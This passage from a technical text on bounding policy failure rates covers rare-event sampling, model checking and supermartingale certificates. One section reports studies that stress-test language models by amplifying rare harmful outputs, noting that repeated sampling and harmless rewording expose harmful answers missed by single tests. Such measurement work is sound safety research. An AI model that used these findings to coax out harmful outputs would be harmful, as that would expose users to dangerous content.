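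The program can set the levels as it runs. It first simulates 1,000 ordinary landings and uses the 100th worst score as the first level. It then generates 900 new landings from the 100 worst. To make each new landing, it slightly changes the gusts and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that preserves the natural distribution of wind. It also rejects any change that takes the landing below the current level. The 100th worst score among these 1,000 landings becomes the next level, and the program repeats the process until the level reaches failure.

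Six levels take $1{,}000 + 5 \times 900 = 5{,}500$ landings. If all the landings at each level were independent, the relative error would be about

$$\sqrt{6 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 23\%.$$

Reducing it to 10% would take about 30,000 landings. In practice it takes more, because new landings resemble the ones they came from.

The score again determines which failures the method can find. Suppose a rotor sometimes stalls just above the pad after an otherwise gentle approach. If the score is based on descent speed, the early levels discard the landings that lead to this failure. Helal and Elvira describe a related weakness in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025). A variant that builds each new sampler around a single best sample can concentrate on one failure region at the expense of the others, so they use several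 samplers at once.

### Searching for failures is a different task

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for failures. A second policy chooses the gust at each step. It receives a reward when the drone fails, and a larger one if the gusts were likely under the wind model. After training, it produces a failure close to the most likely one. The survey by Corso and colleagues covers this and other ways to search for failures.

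The most likely failure doesn't determine the failure rate. The drone's most likely failure occurs in a gust just above 4.75. If the drone failed only in gusts between 4.75 and 4.76, the most likely failure would be practically the same, but the failure rate would be about 20 times lower. Adding the second region, below −4.75, would double the original rate. The opponent's success rate doesn't determine the failure rate either, because it depends on the opponent's skill.

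Searching for failures is still useful before estimating their rate. A failure found this way shows where to focus sampling, and the engineer can fix an obvious defect before measuring how often it occurs.

### Learning from weaker versions of a policy

When a test records only whether the policy failed, the cross-entropy method and subset simulation have no graded score to guide their sampling. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind solved this problem in 2018 by using the failures of earlier versions of the same policy, which fail much more often and are already available from training.

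Uesato and colleagues tested one policy that drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, and another that kept a simulated humanoid on its feet and failed if it fell. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after training on 300,000. They trained a network on failures from earlier in training to predict the failure probability $h(x)$ from a start condition $x$, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose. To estimate the failure rate, they drew start conditions in proportion to $f(x)\sqrt{h(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the probability density of $x$ in ordinary testing, and corrected for the changed sampling with likelihood ratios. The square root is the best choice if $h$ is accurate and chance also affects the outcome after the start. Relative to $f(x)$, a start condition that fails 100 times as often as another is sampled 10 times as often.

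| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, ordinary tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided tests | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, ordinary tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, guided tests | 750 | 15,000 |

Guided tests found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer episodes (medians over five policies), but reduced the testing needed to estimate the failure rate only by factors of 14 and 34. The estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts. The reduction was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover all of a policy's weak spots, while a search has to find only one.

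The approach assumes that the final policy fails in ways related to how earlier versions failed. If late training introduced a new kind of failure, the predictor would rate the start conditions that cause it as safe, and a limited test would probably underestimate $p$. Uesato and colleagues could check their results against 5 million ordinary driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, but that check isn't available to someone who uses the method to avoid running that many episodes.

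### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have since extended the idea of using a weaker, related policy to language models. A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next word or word fragment as the action. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train these models further after their initial training. If the prompt is fixed, all the randomness comes from sampling the model's output, and the model computes the probabilities used in that sampling. The likelihood ratio of an output can therefore be calculated without modeling the outside world.

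The general method is to modify the model so that it produces the unwanted output more often, collect its outputs and reweight them to match the original model's distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), applies this method to estimate how often models give harmful answers to a given request. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

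Testing one answer per request can miss such risks. When Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Harmless rewording of a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for another.

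The evidence for these estimates is weakest where failures are rarest, because the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples. A single failure among 10,000 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with rates from about 2.5 to 560 in a million. Yang and colleagues therefore chose artificial events whose probabilities they could compute accurately by other means, such as the appearance of a particular word. They studied more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on two small models. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the smaller model, 128 samples gave estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true value in 95% of attempts. This doesn't count training the modified model. With training included, the method was still more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling on average.

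The main difficulty was coverage, as with the second gust region. A modified model can learn a few typical ways of producing the unwanted output and miss others that the original model would use. The weights in the sample then look stable because the missed outputs are absent from it. Yang and colleagues state that the observed weights cannot guarantee coverage of unobserved paths. Their results fit this explanation. For outputs that had to contain three words in a fixed order, the method needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. When the words could come in any order, which creates more ways for the event to occur, it needed up to 196 times fewer.

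Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found the same problem in models that write computer code. Reweighting worked well for short expressions that could fail in only one way. For longer functions with several kinds of mistake, its estimates were sometimes far off, because the modified model didn't always reproduce all of them. In those cases they did better by measuring how quickly the failure rate changes with the strength of the modification and extending the trend back to the original model. Overall, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Extrapolation assumes that the trend continues where nobody has measured it, instead of assuming that the modified model reproduces every kind of mistake.

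In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied models that always choose the most likely word, so that chance enters only through the input. They adapted a close relative of subset simulation to the internal signals of small models. Methods that search through possible inputs often found no failures and returned an estimate of zero. Which method scored best depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates, and when the penalty was severe, a method that tended to overestimate could score best. For a safety claim, a tendency to overestimate is better than a tendency to underestimate, but any particular estimate could still be too low.

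### When an estimate becomes a bound

Adding two standard errors to an importance-sampling estimate doesn't give a reliable upper confidence bound, as the drone with two failure regions shows. The binomial bound for ordinary test runs doesn't apply either, because the results are now weights of different sizes.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound for weighted results that holds for a finite number of samples. They use a defensive mixture with a share $\alpha$ of targeted episodes and $1-\alpha$ ordinary ones, so no weight exceeds $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

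$$p \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Here $\bar Z$ is the average of the weighted results, with successes counted as zero, and $\hat V$ is their sample variance. The episodes must be independent, and the engineer must fix the sampler and $n$ before drawing them. The weights must also be exact, which requires known formulas for both densities.

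In the first experiment, a car had to brake behind another without hitting it. A simplified model that assumed strong braking had classified a set of start conditions as safe, but the simulated car braked less hard and crashed from 0.845% of them. The new bound approached this value much faster than the binomial bound did as the number of samples grew.

The second experiment tested whether a simulated quadrotor stays within a range of heights. With a million episodes and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the new bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, while the true failure rate was about 0.0137. The targeted sampler missed some of the failures, but the bound doesn't depend on complete coverage, because 85% of the episodes were ordinary ones.

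Both failure rates are around 1%. The advantage disappears when failures are very rare. At 95% confidence, the last term of the formula is at least $8.6/n$ even if no episode fails, so a bound of one in a million would take at least 8.6 million episodes. The binomial method needs about 3 million without a failure. For the drone's target of 1 in 1,000, the formula requires more than 8,600 landings, while the binomial method needs 2,995 without a failure.

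A better formula couldn't remove this obstacle entirely. Suppose there may be an unknown failure region with probability $s$ that the targeted episodes never reach. Only the ordinary episodes can find it, and they all miss it with probability $(1-(1-\alpha)s)^n$. By the two-worlds argument, a 95% bound can't usually fall below $s$ unless this probability is at most about 5%, which requires

$$(1-\alpha)\,n \gtrsim \frac{3}{s}.$$

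For $s = 10^{-6}$, that is again 3 million ordinary episodes. Rare-event simulation can therefore give a guaranteed bound with far fewer episodes only if the engineer knows something about where failures can occur.

Suppose an engineer can prove that the simulated drone never fails in gusts of up to 4 standard deviations from either side. Stronger gusts have a probability of $6.33 \times 10^{-5}$, so

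$$p = 6.33 \times 10^{-5} \times \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{gust beyond } 4).$$

The engineer now simulates 1,000 landings, all with gusts beyond 4 and otherwise drawn from the wind model. With both failure regions present, about 32 of them fail. Each result is again a zero or a one, so the binomial method applies and gives a 95% upper bound of 4.3% on the conditional failure rate. Multiplying this by the probability of a gust beyond 4 gives a bound on $p$ of 2.7 in a million. Ordinary testing would need about 1.1 million landings without a failure to reach the same bound. The bound is valid for the real drone only if the wind model gives the correct probability of such strong gusts.

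## Computing a bound by abstracting the policy and its environment

A simulation covers only the landings it produces, however cleverly they are sampled. An engineer who knows the equations of the drone's motion, the probability of each fault and the weights of the network can calculate a bound that covers every possible landing in the model. Positions and speeds take infinitely many values, so an abstraction groups the states into finitely many regions, in a way that can overstate the chance of failure but never understate it. Bacci and Parker developed such a method in 2020 and implemented it in a program called MOSAIC.

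### Three models and a recursion

MOSAIC needs three things:

- **The controller.** In each state $s$, the policy picks one action $\pi(s)$ from a finite list, and always the same one.
- **The environment.** An equation $E(s, w)$ gives the next state if the machine executes the sequence of actions $w$ within one time step. This part contains no chance.
- **The faults.** For each action that the policy requests, a fault model gives the probability $f(w)$ of every sequence that may actually execute. A motor might ignore a command with probability 0.1, for example, so that $w$ is empty.

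All the randomness comes from the faults, so each state has only a few possible successors. Let $F_k(s)$ be the probability of failing within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is already a failure, and 0 if $s$ is not a failure and no steps remain. Otherwise

$$F_k(s) = \sum_w f(w)\,F_{k-1}\big(E(s, w)\big),$$

where $f$ belongs to the action $\pi(s)$. For one start state and a short horizon, a computer can simply follow every branch. With two outcomes per step, seven steps give at most 128 branches. But the drone can start anywhere in a region, so there are infinitely many such trees to calculate.

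### From states to boxes

MOSAIC therefore works with boxes. A box gives a range for each variable, such as a height of 2 to 2.5 metres and a descent speed of 0.5 to 0.6 metres per second. The program builds its finite model as follows:

1. Cover the start region with boxes.
2. Split each box into pieces in which the network takes the same action everywhere.
3. For each piece and each possible fault, calculate a new box that contains every possible next state.
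4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the horizon, but stop at any box that touches a failure state and count all of it as failed.

The second step is difficult because inspecting a network's weights doesn't reveal where its action changes. MOSAIC adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network picks a given action and positive elsewhere. It calculates lower and upper limits on that output over the whole box. If both limits are negative, every state in the box leads to this action, and if both are positive, none does. If zero lies between them, MOSAIC halves the box along its widest side and repeats the calculation on each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size. Any box that is still undecided must be treated as allowing both possibilities for the final bound to hold.

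The limits are only approximate because of the network's ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the input $x$ of a unit can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, MOSAIC allows any output $y$ with

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but these conditions allow any output up to 0.5. Smaller boxes narrow the range of $x$, which reduces the error.

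The result is a Markov decision process in which each choice determines which piece of the box the true state lies in, rather than the drone's action, which is already fixed in each piece. A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a finite model, works backwards from the last step and takes the largest failure probability over all choices. MOSAIC uses the model checker PRISM. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes the same workflow with another model checker, Storm, which can return an answer such as "the policy eventually reaches the goal with probability 0.82".

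If the environment already has finitely many states, boxes are unnecessary. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds its model directly from such an environment and includes every action the policy takes with nonzero probability.

### Why the maximum is never too low

Any real start state lies in one piece of the box that contains it. If the choice at every step is the piece that contains the real state, the finite model uses the same action and fault probabilities as the real policy, and after every fault the new box contains the real next state. Whenever the real run fails, its box contains a failure state, so the model counts the run as failed too. The failure probability under these choices is therefore at least the true one, and so is the maximum over all choices.

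Bacci and Parker prove this by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, the claim holds because a box that contains a failed state counts as failed. If it holds for every possible successor with $k-1$ steps left, it also holds for their weighted average, which is the failure probability with $k$ steps left.

The bound applies to every start state in a box at once. The drone's $p$ averages over start states, so an engineer who knows how often landings begin in each box $i$ can combine the bounds $U_i$:

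$$p \le \sum_i \Pr(\text{start in box } i)\,U_i.$$

### What merging states costs

Suppose that each command to a motor fails to execute with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and that the machine crashes after two faults in a row. It runs for three steps and starts with no fault pending. It crashes if the faults hit steps 1 and 2, or if they hit steps 2 and 3 but not step 1, so the exact probability is

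$$0.1^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.019.$$

Now merge the states "no pending fault" and "one pending fault" into a single region. Taking the maximum means assuming the worse of the two at every step. With a fault always pending, each step carries a 10% risk of a crash, and the bound becomes

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271.$$

This upper bound is valid but 14 times too high because the merged model allows behavior that no real machine has. It treats a fault as pending at every step, even if the previous command executed perfectly.

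Refinement means splitting regions again where merging has raised the bound. In this example, the bound falls as the model keeps the two states apart for longer:

| Where the model separates the two states | Bound |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.271 |
| At the start | 0.190 |
| At the start and after step 1 | 0.109 |
| At the start and after steps 1 and 2 | 0.019 |

MOSAIC can't determine in advance which splits will help, so it halves the start boxes whose bound is above the user's threshold and rebuilds the part of the model that follows from them. It repeats this until every start box has a bound below the threshold or the boxes reach a minimum size. If a box's bound is still above the threshold, the box may contain a dangerous start state, or the model may only be too coarse, and the upper bound alone isn't enough to tell which.

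Boxes also lose information about how variables depend on each other. Suppose the policy slows the drone so that its descent speed in metres per second is always half its height in metres. Between heights of 1 and 2 metres, its speed is between 0.5 and 1. The smallest box around these states also includes a height of 1 metre with a descent speed of 1 metre per second, which is twice the drone's actual speed at that height. The calculation has to track what happens from that state as well.

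*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) explains further sources of error in a fixed grid. Its method divides the whole state space into cells and assumes that any action possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. For each random outcome, the method also assumes that the system moves to the reachable cell with the highest failure probability. If the possible next states overlap one cell with a failure probability of 0.3 and three cells with a probability of 0, the calculation uses 0.3, however small the overlap with the first cell.

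To reduce this problem, Katz and colleagues start with a single cell and split it only where the network might take more than one action, so that the small cells lie along the boundaries between actions. They split cells further in safety-critical regions while calculating the probabilities. They used the method on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. One advantage of a grid is that its number of cells doesn't depend on the length of the horizon, whereas MOSAIC may create new boxes at every step.

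### MOSAIC on a pendulum and a cart-pole

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control problems. In one, the policy balances a pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and a speed of rotation. In the other, it balances a pole on a moving cart, and the state has four variables. They trained networks with three layers of 64 units using deep Q-learning for 6,000 episodes. In both problems, each action had a 0.2 probability of being executed twice.

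| | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the state | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| Size of the finite model | up to about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after 50 refinements | up to about 75,000 states |
| Time on a four-core computer | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

The output is a map that gives a bound for each part of the start region. For the pendulum, the upper bound was exactly zero in some parts, so no combination of faults can make the policy fail from there within seven steps. Refinement enlarged the area with a zero bound. For the cart-pole, large parts of the start region had bounds close to zero.

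A bound of zero is a stronger result than any number of successful test episodes could give. But it covers only seven steps, while the training episodes lasted up to 1,000. For the drone, seven steps cover 0.7 seconds of a 20-second landing.

### Policies and winds that are random

Splitting a box by action no longer works if the policy draws its actions at random. The probability of an action usually varies slightly between nearby states, so no piece of a box, however small, has a single set of probabilities.

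Bacci and Parker's follow-up, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), uses an interval Markov decision process, a finite model that gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. To compute the worst case, the model checker can use any probabilities within these limits that add up to 1.

The program finds the limits by solving a mixed-integer optimisation problem, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record whether each ReLU unit is on or off, so the problem can describe the network exactly. The solution gives limits on the scores that the network assigns to its actions. The program then uses the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, to convert these into limits on the probabilities.

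Suppose the drone can descend or hover, and that everywhere in a box the score for descending exceeds the score for hovering by 1 to 2. Softmax then gives descending a probability between 0.73 and 0.88. If descending leads to a later failure with probability 1% and hovering with probability 5%, the model checker has to use the lower limit for descending, which gives a bound of 2.1%, although some states in the box may have a failure probability of only 1.5%. If the range is too wide, the program splits the box. The benchmarks were a bouncing ball, a car's adaptive cruise control and an inverted pendulum, with horizons of 6 to 20 steps.

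Intervals also help with continuous disturbances such as wind, which MOSAIC's list of faults cannot represent. For example, the hovering drone from the section on certainty has to stay within 2 metres of the centre line despite Gaussian pushes. If the whole corridor is one region, the chance of leaving it in one step ranges from about $10^{-15}$ at the centre to $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ at the edge. The bound has to use the edge value at every step, so over 200 steps it is 0.63%, about six times the drone's target.

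Two regions are enough to fix this. The inner one reaches 1 metre from the line, and the outer one covers the rest. A drone in the inner region moves to the outer one with probability at most 2.3% and leaves the corridor with probability at most about $10^{-9}$. A drone in the outer region has at least a 50% chance of returning to the inner one at each step. The bound for a drone that starts at the centre falls to about 0.027%, below the target of 0.1%. The true probability is below one in a billion, but an engineer who only has to meet the target can stop refining here.

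### Training a policy that is easier to check

All these methods take a trained network and try to determine what it does across a region. In *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Zhang and colleagues at East China Normal University instead propose dividing the state space into finitely many abstract states, or cells, before training the policy on them. The network in effect receives the number of a cell rather than the exact position and speed, so it can't behave differently at two points in the same cell.

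*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to policies that choose actions at random. Running the network once per cell, which the paper calls a decision unit, gives the exact action probabilities for every state in that cell, so the method doesn't need limits on the network's scores or the optimisation that finds them. The cells also let the program reuse abstract states it has already met, which slows the growth of the model. In the paper's experiments, the method gave tighter bounds over longer horizons, with less effort, than the best earlier method.

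The bound is still loose because states that share a cell and an action can end up in different places, and the model checker has to assume the worst outcome. Cell size also affects how well the policy can perform. A drone that can't tell a height of 5 centimetres from one of 50 will probably land badly, but very small cells bring back the original number of states. *Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, deals with this by alternating between training and checking. It starts with coarse cells, splits them where the check finds a violation, and continues training on the finer ones.

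Such a bound applies only to a policy trained this way, so a team that already has a good network can't use the method to verify it and has to train a new one. The deployed drone must also round its sensor readings to the same cells as in training.

### How large a problem these methods can handle

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into ten ranges gives 100 regions for the pendulum and 10,000 for the cart-pole. A drone described by its position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation in three dimensions has 12 variables and therefore a trillion regions. Splitting regions only where necessary reduces these numbers, but the published examples remain small.

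A longer horizon makes the model larger and the bound looser. Suppose the chance of a fault in the two-faults example is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10. Over 200 steps, the true probability of two faults in a row is about 0.02%, which would meet the drone's target, but the merged model gives a bound of 18%. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also report that the error of methods that follow a policy over many steps grows with the horizon.

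One remedy is to drop very unlikely branches and count their total probability as failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) prunes the possible outputs of sequence models in a similar way and proves a bound on the resulting error. Certificate functions, which the next section covers, avoid following the branches altogether.

Large networks add another difficulty, because deciding exactly whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output anywhere in a region is NP-hard, and the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of units. Marzari and colleagues note that the most mature tools check only single decisions, for example whether a robot might drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. Such a check can expose a defect, but it doesn't bound $p$, because a series of individually acceptable decisions can still end in a crash.

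Camera images make all of these difficulties worse. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 inputs, and the engineer would also need an equation for what the camera shows in each state. Marzari and colleagues list methods for checking behaviour over many steps, but none of them covers convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) applies the approach to a different kind of problem, where states consist of whole numbers, as in stacking blocks or sliding puzzle tiles. It bounds the probability that the policy ever fails, with no time limit. The program looks for a set of runs that explains why the abstract model is unsafe, then checks whether the real policy could produce them. If it could, the runs give a lower bound on the failure probability. In the two-faults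 example, the merged model contains a crash at the first step, which happens in no real run, so the program would separate the states that made it possible.

The lower bound shows whether a high upper bound reflects a bad policy or a coarse model. Within 12 hours, the program brought the two bounds to within 5 percentage points of each other in 16 of 32 test cases. In ten of those 16, the policy failed with a probability of at least 95%. For a block-stacking policy with four blocks and two layers of 64 units, the program took about two hours to show that the failure probability was between 17% and 19%. The 19% was the lowest upper bound in any of the 32 cases, but it was still 190 times the drone's target. In many of the other 16 cases, the program had established only that the probability was between 10% and 100%.

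General-purpose model checkers did far worse on the same problems. Vinzent and colleagues translated each network into the input languages of five such tools. Storm solved one case, and the other four solved none.

### Estimating the model from observed runs

An engineer who has no equations for the environment can build a finite model from records of what happens. *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Dong, Zhao and Huang) does this for a small wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The model is a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no choices. Its states are levels of risk, based on the distance to the nearest obstacle: more than 3 metres, 2 to 3 metres, and so on down to a crash.

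They sampled 300 runs and counted how often the robot moved from each risk level to each other level. They estimated each transition probability as the share of moves out of the starting level, then analyzed the resulting Markov chain with PRISM. The chain is tiny however large the network is, and it can be used to calculate properties that a crash count doesn't measure, such as how often the robot recovers after reaching the highest risk level. They used it to study how such properties change during training and under stronger sensor noise.

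But the result is an estimate, not an upper bound. If none of the 300 runs had ended in a crash, every estimated crash probability would be zero and the model checker would report perfect safety, even though 300 clean runs support a bound of only about 1%, as the section on test runs showed. Dong and colleagues point out that confidence intervals for the final results are possible, but they didn't calculate any. They chose the number of runs by checking that the results had stopped changing.

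The chain also averages over different situations, whereas MOSAIC takes the maximum, and more runs would not remove this problem. In the two-faults example, suppose an engineer merges the two states and estimates the crash probability per step from an unlimited number of three-step runs. The estimate is 0.64% per step, so the chain gives a 1.9% probability of a crash within three steps. This is almost exactly right for a machine that starts with no pending fault, but the true probability for a machine that starts with one is 10.9%. Similarly, a robot 1.5 metres from a wall may be driving towards it or away from it.

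In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues divide the start states of an underwater vehicle into small regions and use a verification tool to check the paths that begin in each. They then weight the results by how often the vehicle is expected to start in each region. Because they estimate these weights from data, the total is an estimate even when the results for individual regions are proven.

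Intervals that contain the true transition probabilities with high confidence can recover part of the guarantee. *DARSY* (2026), a tool for systems with unknown equations, uses intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least $1-\beta$, and when they are, the model checker's worst case is a valid bound. The tool counts any run that leaves the modelled region as a failure, since the data don't describe what happens outside it. The allowed error $\beta$ has the same role as $\delta$ in a test campaign, so a bound of this kind, unlike MOSAIC's, needs a confidence level.

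Spreading the allowed error over many intervals takes a lot of data. Suppose a model has 100,000 regions, and the engineer needs to show for each that an unobserved transition has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. At 95% confidence overall, each interval has an error probability of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and requires about 14,500 observed steps, or 1.45 billion in total. Testing the drone directly takes 2,995 landings without a failure, which is about 600,000 steps. But the model gives a bound for each start region rather than only an average, and the engineer can reuse the data to check other policies if the records cover their actions.

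*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) reduces the number of probabilities by estimating each variable separately. With four variables and ten ranges for each, a region has 40 transition probabilities instead of 10,000. The method is valid only if chance affects the variables independently given the current state and action, and the engineer must also know how sharply the motion can change between nearby states. Compared with a leading method that estimates the joint probabilities, it raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points and used up to 23 times less memory. The benchmarks included a pendulum and a robot with four variables.

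## Proving a bound with a certificate function

A certificate function assigns each state a number that is low where episodes start and high in unsafe states. If no step raises this number on average, the policy rarely reaches an unsafe state, however long the episode lasts. Proving this requires checking only single steps, whereas finite models grow with the horizon because a program has to follow the policy from step to step.

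### Why a quantity that does not rise seldom gets large

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose average next value, given everything that has happened so far, is at most its present value. For example, a gambler's money is a supermartingale if no bet in the casino favours the gambler. Someone who enters such a casino with 1 euro and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding 1,000 euros.

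To see why, suppose the gambler goes home on reaching $1/\varepsilon$ euros, and let $r$ be the probability that this happens. Going home early doesn't make the game favourable, so the average final amount is still at most 1. The successful evenings alone contribute at least $r/\varepsilon$ to that average, and no evening contributes less than zero. Therefore

$$\frac{r}{\varepsilon} \le 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r \le \varepsilon.$$

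This is Ville's inequality, which also justified the running score for test flights.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, applied the inequality to policies that have to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. Their certificate is a continuous function $V$ of the state that is never negative and meets three conditions:

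1. $V(x) \le 1$ in every start state.
2. $V(x) \ge 1/\varepsilon$ in every unsafe state.
3. In every other state, until the policy reaches the goal, $V$ falls on average by at least some fixed amount $\eta > 0$ per step:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \le V(x) - \eta.$$

The third condition need not hold where $V$ is above $1/\varepsilon$. If all three conditions hold, then with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ the policy reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state. The paper writes $p$ for $1-\varepsilon$, so its threshold for unsafe states is $1/(1-p)$.

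By Ville's inequality, $V$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The average decrease in $V$ rules out the other kind of failure, in which the policy wanders forever without reaching the goal. Since $V$ starts at 1 or less, falls by at least $\eta$ per step on average and cannot go below zero, it takes at most $1/\eta$ steps on average for the policy to reach the goal or for $V$ to reach $1/\varepsilon$.

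The guarantee holds for every start state, and the same argument gives a bound of $\varepsilon V(x_0)$ for each start state $x_0$. Averaging these bounds over the start states gives a bound on the drone's $p$.

### A walk worked by hand

Suppose a robot stands at position 0 on a line. At each step it moves one place toward danger with probability 0.1 and one place away with probability 0.9. Danger is at position 4 and the goal at position −4. Try $V(x) = 8^x$. Its average after one step is

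$$0.1 \times 8^{x+1} + 0.9 \times 8^{x-1} = 0.9125 \times 8^x,$$

so it falls by 8.75% per step. It equals 1 at the start and $8^4 = 4{,}096$ at the danger. The robot therefore fails with probability at most 1 in 4,096, and the proof took one line of arithmetic.

Other bases give other bounds:

| Function | Average change per step | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| $2^x$ | −35% | 1 in 16 |
| $3^x$ | −40% | 1 in 81 |
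| $8^x$ | −8.75% | 1 in 4,096 |
| $9^x$ | 0 | 1 in 6,561 |
| $10^x$ | +9% | none |

The function $9^x$ does not fall on average at each step, so it fails the third condition and does not prove that the robot reaches the goal. Ville's inequality still applies, and it bounds the probability of failure at 1 in 6,561. If the line had no goal and went on forever, the robot would reach the danger with exactly this probability. With the goal at −4, the true probability is 1 in 6,562.

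The best certificate is the failure probability itself, up to scale. Let $F(x)$ be the probability of eventually failing from state $x$. It is 1 in unsafe states, and on average it does not change from one step to the next, because it already accounts for every possible next step. For the endless walk, dividing $F(x)$ by its value at the start gives $9^x$. A certificate is unnecessary when $F$ is already known, but this result explains why certificates can be tight.

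In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) prove that, for a broad class of goals, some certificate gives a bound as close to the true probability as desired. In a system with finitely many states, a certificate can match that probability exactly. In their example, a walk starts at 10, moves up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49, and stops if it reaches 0. The probability that it reaches 0 is 67.0%. A certificate that counts any walk reaching 50 as never reaching 0 proves a lower bound of 62%, and moving that cutoff to 100 raises the bound to 66.4%. A loose bound therefore often means that the search for a certificate stopped too early.

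### Deadlines and unlimited gusts

A reach-avoid certificate has no time limit, but the drone fails if it is not standing on the pad by step 200. The percentage by which the certificate falls can cover the deadline too. In the walk, $8^x$ is at least $1/512$ everywhere short of the goal. If the walk is still going after 200 steps, its average has shrunk by a factor of $0.9125$ two hundred times, so

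$$\Pr(\text{unfinished after 200 steps}) \le 512 \times 0.9125^{200} \approx 0.000006.$$

Adding the 1 in 4,096 for danger gives a total failure rate of at most 0.025%, deadline included.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use this percentage form of the third condition. They prove that it is equivalent to the original and gives a strictly tighter bound on the probability of success. They needed the tighter bound because they chain several certified policies, each steering the system into the region where the next takes over. The failure bounds add up along the chain, so a landing split into approach, descent and touchdown would need a bound of about 1 in 3,000 for each stage to meet the drone's target.

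Unlimited gusts cause a different problem. The third condition uses the value of $V$ after the next step, so $V$ must be defined wherever that step can end. Many papers define $V$ only on a bounded region and assume that the system never leaves it. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that many systems have no such region, and that the guarantee of Žikelić and colleagues then fails. Requiring $V \ge 1/\varepsilon$ everywhere outside the region restores the guarantee.

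The hovering drone with Gaussian pushes, from the section on certainty, has no such region either. Since it eventually leaves its corridor with probability 1, only a bound over a fixed horizon is possible, and a function that rises slowly can provide one. If $V$ rises by at most $c$ per step on average and is at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state, then

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe within } T \text{ steps}) \le \frac{V(x_0) + cT}{\lambda}.$$

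With $x$ again the drone's distance from the centre line in metres, take $V(x) = e^{4x^2}$, which is 1 at the centre and about 8.9 million at the edge of the corridor. Its average after one step works out to $\sqrt2\,e^{2x^2}$. This exceeds $V(x)$ by at most 0.414, at the centre, and is far below it near the edge. For 200 steps from the centre, the bound is

$$\frac{1 + 0.414 \times 200}{8{,}900{,}000} \approx 0.000009.$$

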